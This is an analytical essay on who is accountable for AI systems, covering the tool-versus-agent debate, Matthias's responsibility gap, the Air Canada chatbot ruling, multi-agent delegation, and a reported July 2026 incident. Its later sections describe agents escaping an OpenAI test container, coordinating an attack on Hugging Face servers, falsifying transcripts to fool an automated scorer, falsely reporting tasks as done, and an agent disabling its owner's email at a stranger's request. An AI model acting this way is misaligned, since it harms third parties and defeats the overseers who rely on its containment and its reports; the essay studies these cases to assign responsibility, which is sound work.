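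As De George's list shows, people who accept every step of the argument can still disagree about who should pay. A software company may build a diagnostic program, a hospital may own it and a nurse may run it. The argument also doesn't show that existing law is good enough. Steamboats, cars and nuclear reactors were all tools, and legislatures wrote new rules for each.

### Agency and accountability

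People can be accountable for what an AI system does even if the system is more than a tool. Employers are held responsible for their employees' carelessness at work, although employees have as much agency as anyone. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a more extreme example, in which an army officer arms a child soldier and the child kills civilians. The child has intentions and makes choices, but most people would hold the officer responsible. Similarly, proof that AI systems have agency would not by itself excuse a company that had released one.

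A lack of agency doesn't make anybody responsible. Lightning has no agency, and nobody is responsible when it burns down a house. If a hammer falls from a scaffold and injures someone, the builder who left it on the edge is responsible because she left it there. The case for holding people accountable for AI likewise rests on what they did, whether they designed the system, sold it, gave it a task or failed to check it.

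Whether the machine is an agent still matters, because it bears on how much control those people had and whether the machine could share the blame.

### Harari and Margaryan

In a 2025 television interview, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and warned that it might take power away from people. In his book *Nexus* (2024), he contrasts AI with knives and bombs, which do not decide whom to kill.

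The history of the atomic bomb supports his argument. Franck's committee and Oppenheimer's panel disagreed about how to use the bomb, but both assumed that a government would choose the target. By contrast, it is possible that nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target in July 2026.

In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) replies that Harari has misunderstood what an agent is. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on its own thinking. Machines cannot currently do these things, in her view, so a person who uses AI is the only agent involved. She also thinks that describing AI as a rival does damage. She agrees with the philosopher Thomas Fuchs that it transfers agency from people to whoever designs and controls the machines, even though it seems to transfer agency to the machines themselves.

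Harari and Margaryan disagree partly about the meaning of a word. A chess program can find a move that its programmers never thought of, which is a decision in Harari's sense, but it isn't an agent in Margaryan's sense because it doesn't reflect on why it plays chess.

Her definition has become harder to apply since she wrote it. An AI agent that writes software can draft a plan, run tests, detect a failure and try something else, which at least resembles forethought and self-regulation. She could answer that the agent has no real intentions, but no agreed test would settle the matter.

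Margaryan also says that AI should remain firmly under human control. This is a sensible recommendation, but it doesn't describe AI as it is, and ordinary tools such as hammers don't require it. If people could lose control of AI, calling it a tool expresses a hope about how they will build and use it.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They call AI a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

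That September, they restated the thesis in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so institutions have many chances to intervene. A doctor who consults a chatbot, for example, is still subject to malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation. They also argued that many limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. If a company's bank refuses payments above $1,000, a more capable bill-paying program still can't make a $1 million payment.

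This is the most useful version of the tool view, because people can learn from it what they must do to keep AI a tool. The bank's limit works only if the program can't get around it, perhaps by sending a thousand small payments or persuading an employee to raise the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor think controlling AI this way does not seem particularly hard, even if the AI's goals are faulty.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against part of this view. The models did harm during a test, before any customer had deployed them, which shows that accountability can't wait until deployment. They also got out of an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this doesn't show good containment is impossible, because the containment was poor and OpenAI had missed signs of trouble.

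The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This objection is right about accountability, because factories could take thirty years to adopt a machine that still nobody can control.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeated in July that the framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* two weeks later thought their companies might be close to automating AI research.

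### Five conditions for an ordinary tool

A person who uses a hammer is normally accountable for what it does, with good reason. The hammer works only when someone uses it, and the user chooses both the goal and the means. She can predict what it will do, it stops when she stops, and other people can trace its effects to her. More complicated machines meet only some of these conditions.

| Condition | Hammer | Aircraft autopilot | Chatbot |
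|---|---|---|---|
| It acts only when someone uses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user chooses the means | Yes | Partly | No |
| The user can predict its behaviour | Yes | Mostly | Only roughly |
| It stops when the user stops | Yes | No | Yes |
| People can trace its effects to a use | Usually | Yes | Usually |

A pilot who tells the autopilot to hold 30,000 feet chooses the goal, and the autopilot makes the small adjustments needed to stay there. Engineers specified how it makes those adjustments, so a trained pilot can usually predict the result. But in 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines flight approaching San Francisco thought an automatic system was maintaining their speed when it was not. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

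An autopilot is designed to keep working after the pilot stops. In 2005 the pilots of a Helios Airways flight to Athens passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew the planned route and then circled until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died. Investigators used the flight recorders to work out what had happened.

A chatbot produces text only when someone sends it a message. But a user who asks for advice on a tax return doesn't choose what the chatbot writes and can't tell beforehand whether it will be correct. Asking the same question twice may produce different answers. A saved conversation shows which question led to which answer, but it may not show why the chatbot gave that answer.

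The chatbot therefore fails conditions that the autopilot largely meets, but it also meets one that the autopilot doesn't, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale from tool to agent. AI agents that make tool calls and start sub-agents put more of these conditions in doubt.

It is also unclear who "the user" of a chatbot is. When an airline puts one on its website, a customer uses it to get information, and the airline uses it to answer customers. The airline can test the chatbot, correct it or take it down, but the customer can only ask it questions.

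All five conditions are reasons to hold the user in particular responsible. If the user can't predict what a machine will do, this weakens the case against her but not necessarily the case against the manufacturer, who may know much more. An airline is strictly liable to passengers up to a threshold whether a pilot or an autopilot was flying. Responsibility is harder to assign when even the manufacturer can't predict what the machine will do.

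### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn will do harm for which nobody can fairly answer:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine controls its design. The operating manual then transfers control to the user by telling her what the machine will do.
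3. A machine that learns while it works can change its own rules. The manufacturer can't predict what it will do, and no manual can tell the user.
4. Neither of them then has enough control over what the machine does, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible.

Matthias uses a candle to illustrate how responsibility normally passes to the user. Everyone knows how a candle works, so if someone uses one normally and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

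His examples of learning machines include lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office building. Suppose one leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it must make some mistakes. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but it could not have predicted this particular delay. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and it runs into a child.

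Matthias doesn't think society can solve the problem by giving up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. He therefore expects the gap to grow.

Most of today's chatbots don't learn quite as he described. Developers normally fix a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, before release and change them only in later versions. This gives developers more control than the lift manufacturer had, because they can test the version that customers will use. But they still can't work out what the model will say by reading its parameters as a list of rules. They have to test it and observe, as Matthias said of the neural networks of his day, and no set of tests covers everything that millions of users might ask.

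### Accepting the risk

The best reply to Matthias is that a person can be responsible for harm she could not control when it happened. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she knew it might happen and chose to drive. A company that releases an AI system knowing it will sometimes make dangerous mistakes is in a similar position.

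This reply rejects the argument's premise that fair blame requires control at the moment of the harm. Matthias anticipated part of it. He accepted that manufacturers can predict a learning machine's mistakes statistically, but thought this didn't help assign responsibility, because a statistic doesn't guarantee that any particular machine will work.

That seems wrong. One of Matthias's own examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. Suppose it gives a false alarm to 2 of every 100 healthy patients. Nobody can predict which patients will be affected, but a clinic that tests 1,000 healthy people should expect about 20. If the clinic could easily have offered them a second test before surgery but didn't, it is fair to blame it for the unnecessary operations.

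If a second test is impossible and the program saves many lives, the clinic may have been right to use it. In that case, nobody deserves blame for the false alarms, which is no stranger than a blameless accident with a well-made car. Matthias himself says society often treats accidents as nobody's fault and shares the cost through taxes or insurance.

The reply does not cover harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, and the chapter concedes that a gap may remain there. This category is smaller than it looks. The maker of the robot dog could not have known that it would learn to gallop, but could easily have foreseen that a robot that changes how it walks might knock over a child. The category also shrinks with experience. After July 2026, no AI developer can plausibly say that it had no reason to expect a model to break out of a test. Ordinary technology that cannot learn leaves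 such gaps too, as Midgley's refrigerants did when they damaged the ozone layer.

The chapter is less convincing when it calls the user, such as the occupant of a self-driving car that hits a cyclist, "the most obvious culprit". The occupant knows that self-driving cars sometimes crash, but the manufacturer knows how often, in what conditions and what it would cost to make crashes rarer. If people are responsible because they knowingly take a risk, the manufacturer is at least as responsible as the occupant. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act likewise makes a company, not the user, responsible for how the car drives.

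### Responsibility without fault

Johnson describes two other replies that start from the fact that people often take responsibility for things that were not their fault. Matteo Santoro and colleagues pointed to strict liability, which does not depend on control. Michael Nagenborg and colleagues argued that taking responsibility for dangerous products is part of an engineer's job, whether or not she can control what the products do.

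Strict liability refutes half of Matthias's argument, the claim that manufacturers and operators could not be liable for a learning machine's actions. The law can make people liable without fault, as it did in *Rylands v. Fletcher*. But strict liability does not refute his other claim, that they could not be morally responsible, because a court can order a careful company to compensate the injured child without implying that anyone there did wrong.

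The engineers' duty comes closer to addressing the point. Someone who accepts a job that includes answering for its dangers, and later refuses to investigate or explain an accident, can deserve blame for refusing, though not for the accident itself.

Johnson replies that responsibility gaps result from human choices. People might decide to use machines that nobody understands or controls, but leaving nobody accountable for those machines would be a separate decision, because people could still require the manufacturer to explain and pay. She relies on Bovens's definition of accountability, which concerns relationships between people rather than how a machine works.

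She also denies that technology has to develop towards machines beyond human control. Researchers, funders, regulators and customers all influence what gets built. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) similarly argue that developers could do more to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

Johnson is right that a machine's complexity doesn't force society to excuse everyone, so a gap in accountability is not inevitable. But this doesn't fully answer Matthias's worry about fairness, because a shared practice can be unjust. If a town agreed to blame the lift mechanic for every delay, that would not make him guilty. Johnson's stronger point is that people choose to build and release uncontrollable machines. If they have a safer alternative, they can deserve blame for that choice, which leads back to the argument about risk.

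Another option is to make the machine itself legally responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can divide up for practical reasons. It describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If such a system does harm, there may be no human to sue. The paper compares it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to compensate victims when the owner is far away or unknown, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious.

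The comparison shows that even a thing with no agency can be a defendant, but seizing a ship works because ships are valuable. If an AI system has no money, the only thing to seize is its software, which might be worthless to anyone else. A company might also set up risky AI systems as separate legal persons with few assets to protect its own. The proposal therefore makes most sense for systems that have money but no identifiable owner, and even for those it would provide a source of payment without settling who is to blame.

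### Gaps that do no harm

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a gap might not matter much. One purpose of blame is to prevent the same wrong from happening again, but a programmer may be able to correct a faulty system without punishing anyone. Another is to affirm that the victim mattered, which a funeral can also do. Even if a gap doesn't matter much, Matthias could still be right that one exists.

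The chapter's argument is correct about some cases. If an adaptive lift makes someone late and an engineer adjusts it the next day, looking for someone to blame would be pointless. The argument is much weaker for serious harm. Companies don't always look for faults they have the skill to fix. For example, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 restored the hardware protection only after regulators stepped in. A funeral would not have told the families why the patients died. The chapter does not claim that a gap would always be harmless.

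### "The user did it" and "the machine did it"

Companies can use either description of AI to avoid blame. If AI is a tool, a company can say the customer misused it. American gun makers have long benefited from the same reasoning. In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against them over crimes that other people commit with guns, with exceptions for defective weapons and some other cases. Tesla has likewise blamed the driver in the *Benavides* appeal.

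The user often deserves some of the blame, as the driver did in that case. But blaming only the user is an evasion, because the manufacturer also decides what warnings to give and how easy the product is to misuse.

If AI is an agent, a company can blame the machine rather than take responsibility itself. The philosopher Wasserziehr warns in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more people treat AI systems as human, the more easily the systems' creators can escape responsibility. The best-known legal example is a small claim against Air Canada.

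In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight after a grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but employees later said this was not allowed. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation*, Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares.

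The airline argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for requesting the fare, and that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments in February 2024. The tribunal said that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). It called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

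The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that the tribunal also thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), an employee who may not have been a lawyer represented Air Canada, and apparently neither side offered evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. The airline had not explained its defence, and the tribunal interpreted it as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The case therefore doesn't show that Air Canada's lawyers had developed a theory of robot responsibility, as people sometimes suggest. A small-claims decision like this one also doesn't bind other courts.

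The defence would probably have failed even if the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was an agent. If a call-centre employee had carelessly given Moffatt the same wrong advice, Air Canada would normally have been liable. The airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, which was a good reason to hold the airline responsible whether the chatbot was a tool or an agent.

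California has since barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the user was at fault.

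## What changes when a tool can call other tools and direct other agents?

Air Canada's chatbot worked on one company's website and could only answer questions, so the tribunal had little trouble deciding who was accountable for it. An AI agent can pass its work to other programs and agents. Each hand-off adds a decision the user did not make, and often involves another company.

### An unpaid dental bill

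In a hypothetical case, the manager of a dental practice asks an AI assistant to chase overdue bills. The assistant starts a sub-agent and tells it to email every patient whose payment is more than 30 days late. Some email addresses are missing from the practice's files, so the sub-agent picks a program from an online marketplace to find them. The program sends those patients' names to an outside service, which returns an address for each. One address is for a shared inbox at a patient's old workplace, and a former colleague reads her itemised bill.

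| Step | What it settled | Who could have known of the danger | What the records might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | That someone should chase the bills, but not how | She knew that the bills were confidential | Her request |
| Assistant | The wording of the sub-agent's instructions | Its developer could have known that conditions get lost when an agent rewrites a request | The instructions, if the deployer logs messages between agents |
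| Sub-agent | Which program to use for the missing addresses | Its developer could have known that marketplace programs are often unsafe | The installation, but perhaps not the reason for it |
| Program | Which service to call, as its author had decided in advance | The author could have checked how old the service's addresses were | That a call took place, perhaps without the name or the answer |
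| Outside service | Which address to return | The company running it knew the address was old | A query from an unknown customer |

Nobody had all the facts. The manager did not know that anyone would look up addresses, and the company running the service did not know that anyone would send dental bills to those addresses. The program might have been adequate for posting Christmas cards. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with agents, because every component can pass its own safety review and the combination can still do harm. But the paper also cites a finding that more than 90 per cent of the popular add-ons on one agent marketplace failed a security review, so a developer who lets its agents install whatever they find there can't claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

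One proposal is to divide responsibility according to how much each party's conduct raised the chance of harm. Suppose the chain had a 20 per cent chance of sending a bill to the wrong person. If the manager had told the assistant to use only the addresses on file, the chance would have been close to zero, so she contributed about 20 percentage points. If the service had marked its old addresses, the chance would have been 5 per cent, so the company running it contributed 15. The contributions add up to more than 20 because either change alone would have removed most of the risk. If these two parties bear all of the responsibility, the manager's share is about 57 per cent and the company's about 43 per cent.

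However, a party bears a share only if it should reasonably have foreseen the harm. If the company running the service could not have foreseen that a customer would use its data for medical bills, its share is zero. Institutions that could have closed the gap, for example by certifying programs, bear whatever the parties do not. The formula is useful because it separates causing a harm from being able to foresee it. But the result depends heavily on a yes-or-no judgement about foresight, which the parties would dispute. The probabilities are also hard to know, and Hu and colleagues accept that investigators would have to estimate them from records and by rerunning the task with one element changed.

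### The five conditions of an ordinary tool

The dental practice's chain fails most of the conditions that make it fair to hold a hammer's user accountable for what the hammer does.

It acts only loosely in response to use. The manager made the original request, but she doesn't know the address program exists, so it is odd to say she is using it. Some agents also act without any new request. *Agents of Chaos* describes OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, which by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention.

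The manager doesn't choose the means either, since she delegated the job to avoid that choice. She can't predict what the chain will do. The assistant's developer can't either, because it doesn't know which programs the marketplace will offer next month.

The chain may also continue after she closes the assistant's window. A sub-agent that is already working won't necessarily stop, and no one can take back an email that a stranger has read. Whether anyone can trace the harm back to her request depends on the records that several companies happened to keep.

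Unlike a chatbot or an autopilot, a chain of agents can fail all five conditions, but some of these failures are avoidable. The deployer can require a human to start each task, build a stop button that reaches every sub-agent and keep thorough records. But it can't let the user choose every step without giving up the benefit of delegation. As the chain gets longer, there is therefore less reason to blame the user, unless she chose to give the agents dangerous permissions, and more reason to blame the companies that decided what agents may install, spend or send. Those limits are among the few things a human decided in advance.

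### How attribution decays

Small gaps in the records can make a long chain of hand-offs hard to reconstruct. Suppose each hand-off has a 95 per cent chance of being recorded correctly, independently of the others. The chance of reconstructing a chain of five hand-offs in full is then 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent. For ten hand-offs it is about 60 per cent. To reconstruct 95 per cent of ten-step chains, each hand-off would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of being recorded correctly.

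In practice, record losses are probably not independent. If one company runs the whole chain on one logging system, either all the records survive or none do, and a ten-step chain is no harder to reconstruct than a two-step one. The calculation better fits chains that cross several companies, since each company has its own system and its own reasons for keeping or deleting data.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well people can trace an agent's actions. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth is the average length of chain recovered. Suppose the dental sub-agent sends 100 emails at the end of a five-step chain, and investigators can trace 80 through all five steps but the other 20 through only two. Completeness is 80 per cent and the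 average depth is 4.4. The average is close to five even though a fifth of the emails have no documented connection to the manager's request.

Besides tracing the chain, an investigator needs a usable record of each action, the context in which it happened, enough detail to check whether it broke a rule, and protection against tampering. If the practice forbids agents to install programs without approval, but its logs have no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the logs whether the sub-agent broke the rule, even if they contain millions of events.

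Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is true of explanations, because a company can't explain what it can't reconstruct, but liability doesn't always depend on auditability. The operator of a nuclear plant must pay even if nobody ever finds out which valve failed, and a legislature could make the dental practice pay the patient on the same basis. Poor records would then be the practice's problem when it tried to recover the money from somebody else. The auditability measures also trace harm to a component, such as a program or an agent, and someone still has to decide which person or company should answer for it.

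### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues would pass liability up the chain as it passes among subcontractors. One company's agent might give work to a second company's agent, which passes part of it to a third company's agent. If the third agent makes a mistake, the first company claims from the second, which then claims from the third. The law of human sub-agents often works similarly. Passing claims along this way helps the companies if they can all pay, but it does less for the patient, whose only contract is with the dental practice.

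In a long chain, nobody can reasonably expect the manager to check an agent four steps away. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a "liability firebreak", named after the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading. At certain points in the chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens downstream or stop and ask the human for new authority.

An AI agent has no money, so the company that supplies it would have to accept liability instead. That could work well. If one billing task in 10,000 causes a loss of £5,000, the supplier can cover the risk by charging an extra 50p a task. Liability would also give the supplier a reason to stop its agents from installing unsafe programs, which the manager cannot do.

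Stopping to ask a human works only if she understands the request well enough to judge it. The manager can answer "May I send your patients' names to this company?", and she would probably say no. Asking her "Sub-task 14 requires elevated permissions. Continue?" would only make her responsible for something she doesn't understand, which is Elish's moral crumple zone. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this, and add that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. They therefore want agents to interrupt only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, would need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting it. The firebreak is still a proposal, and nobody yet knows whether suppliers would accept the first option at a price customers would pay.

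### Agents that obey strangers

The dental example assumes that instructions come from the user at the top of the chain. *Agents of Chaos* tested what happens when other people can also reach the agent. The researchers set up six agents using OpenClaw. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual computer, and access to email and a chat server. The agents could run commands on their computers and edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

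The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, wasted resources in endless loops and passed unsafe practices to one another.

In the best-known case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it disabled its whole email client. This cut off its own access to the mail and left its owner without a working email system, but the message remained with the email provider. The owner's mail server was not destroyed, although people sometimes say it was.

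The stranger asked only for a deletion, the owner had given the agent control of its email without a suitable tool, and the model's developer had not trained it to find a proportionate response. None of them chose the outcome. I think the owner and the developer are more accountable than the stranger, because a well-designed assistant should not let a stranger do this much damage with a polite request.

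In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. A log made up only of the agents' own reports will contain the same mistakes.

The study can't show how common these failures are, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one example of each. The agents also resisted some attacks, such as a request to help send email in somebody else's name. Anyone who could send these agents a message had some chance of directing them. But humans started most of the agents' actions, and the features that let agents act by themselves often didn't work. The results are therefore better evidence about confused authority over agents than about agents acting independently.

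### Delegation and cheating

Delegation may also change what people ask for. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues reported thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the studies tested honesty by asking participants to report the result of a die roll they had seen. Participants earned more money for reporting a higher number and faced no punishment for lying.

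When participants reported die rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them. Among those who gave it explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", about three-quarters were honest. Among those who instead set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, only 12 to 16 per cent chose full accuracy.

This is probably because a goal lets people profit from a lie without telling one or asking for one. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to business, since the stakes were a few cents and people may have taken the profit setting as an invitation to lie. But most people give an AI agent goals, not rules. A manager who tells an AI assistant to "get this money in by Friday, whatever it takes" may never learn that it threatened a patient with a lawsuit. She would still deserve some of the blame, because she made a threat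 more likely and arranged not to hear about it.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to. When told to cheat as much as possible, the language models usually complied, but human agents did so less than half the time, even though they would have earned more by complying. Explicitly forbidding the model to cheat in that particular task reduced the cheating but rarely eliminated it.

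This suggests that a chain of people has a safeguard that a chain of AI agents may lack. A dishonest order that passes through five employees needs all five to comply. If each had a 40 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, the order would get through about 1 per cent of the time. If each had a 90 per cent chance, it would get through 59 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since colleagues influence one another and a boss can choose whom to ask, but they show how a few reluctant people can make a dishonest order much less likely to get through.

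### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to direct one another. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

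OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking. According to its technical report, the company wanted to measure what the models could do without restraint and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A smaller number used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also with reduced safeguards.

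The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and communicated through an internal OpenAI service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of what they did there. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

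METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, although early press reports said they were looking for the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scoring program to reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

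No human told any of these agents to attack Hugging Face. One agent became a leading coordinator. METR estimates that, while active, this agent sent about 10 per cent of the assignments on the message board, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents passed that work on. In their recorded reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Yet of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

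People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before that.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent use an earlier message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
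| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service | They took the service offline and blocked known weaknesses; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into its servers | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |
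| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored | It told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on 21 July |

OpenAI failed to act on some of these warnings, as Axios noted, and that is a more serious fault than missing them. On 27 June the responders understood that agents were using an internal service to communicate, and somebody decided that the test could continue. That may have looked reasonable at the time, since there was no known victim. Restarting the tests on 7 July is much harder to defend, because responders had found two days earlier that agents had taken over the same service.

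OpenAI had chosen the task, removed the filters, built the container and seen it leak, so there was no responsibility gap. Perhaps nobody predicted that 700 agents would organise a joint attack, but the container existed to prevent agents from escaping and damaging other people's computers.

Individual responsibility was spread across many people. One team saw the message board in May, other staff dealt with it in June, and the leaders responsible in July did not understand what it meant. The public reports don't name anyone or identify who approved the restart, so outsiders can't tell how much blame any one person deserves.

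DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects to the idea that the model "went rogue", because human choices defined the episode. He writes that the system never abandoned its assigned objective, even after the container failed. He is right about the human choices, but the August reports complicate his second point, because some agents took on goals beyond the one OpenAI first set. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and at least one noted that it had drifted from its original assignment.

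### Whose agents were they?

Hugging Face knew how AI agents had attacked it long before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It could reconstruct the sequence of the attack, list the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. But when it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents.

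While investigating, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records, as it told OpenAI on 20 July. But the connection became clear only when OpenAI came forward and the two companies compared the stolen passwords and keys. Hugging Face might eventually have followed the clue by itself, but a less forthcoming developer could have delayed the discovery for much longer, and a criminal would not have come forward.

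Investigators could therefore see the end of the chain in great detail without knowing where it began. It mattered much more to Hugging Face that OpenAI had launched all 700 agents than which one had found the decisive weakness. Under attribution completeness, every missing link counts equally, but the link to a person or company matters more to a victim than all the others.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every agent a digital identity for signing its messages. This would help with agents that stay within the system, but agents that have escaped from a test might not sign anything. They might also use a stolen identity, as these agents did when they logged in with other people's passwords.

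METR's investigation was a limited form of accountability in Bovens's sense. OpenAI invited the investigators, gave them access for six days and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important without an explanation. The agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response, so METR could not question why people had let the test continue. METR also had no power to impose consequences, and it acknowledged weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

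### Companies are long chains too

The best reason to doubt that any of this is new is that companies have always acted through long chains. A shopper buys a shirt from a retailer, which bought it from an importer, which hired a factory, which may have hired another. If the dye burns her skin, she can often claim compensation without knowing who mixed it. DeBardeleben considers a version of this objection, which is that people hold the companies that make and use autopilots and medical devices responsible, rather than the devices themselves, and could do the same with agents. He thinks this is partly right, and so do I. Nothing about the July attack makes it unfair to hold OpenAI accountable.

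Software can also leave better records than people do, because a program can store every message it sends, while an employee may forget a telephone call or lie about it. Keeping good records need not slow agents down much. In tests that Nian and colleagues report, checking each action beforehand and keeping a record that reveals tampering added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. At that rate, a chain of ten steps would take less than a tenth of a second longer. Hugging Face took hours to do an analysis that it says would usually have taken days. No investigator has ever had a written record of what a thousand employees were thinking, but METR could read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

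But those records were not entirely reliable. The agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsified passages it saw were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at humans, but it could not rule out others that were harder to detect. METR also had too much material to read, so it relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

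These problems have solutions. For instance, a company can store its logs where agents can't alter them, and many do this to guard against dishonest employees. A difference that is harder to remove is that an ordinary company's chain is made up of people, who may refuse an improper order because they think it is wrong, or because they could lose their jobs or go to prison. DeBardeleben calls the lack of any equivalent for AI "accountability asymmetry". The agent has no career to protect when it chooses what to do, although a court can fine the company afterwards and engineers can retrain the model.

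The threat of punishment must therefore work through the people who set the agent's limits, and they have to act before the agent does. One way to do this is already common in companies, where the clerk who enters an invoice usually can't approve the payment. DeBardeleben recommends the same separation for AI, so that the system proposing an action is never the only one to approve and audit it. The reviewer must also be different enough from that system to reach a different decision. If OpenAI had asked another copy of its research model to approve the attack on 11 July, that copy might well have approved it, judging by the conduct of the copies already on the message board.

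## Who is being held to account for what AI agents do?

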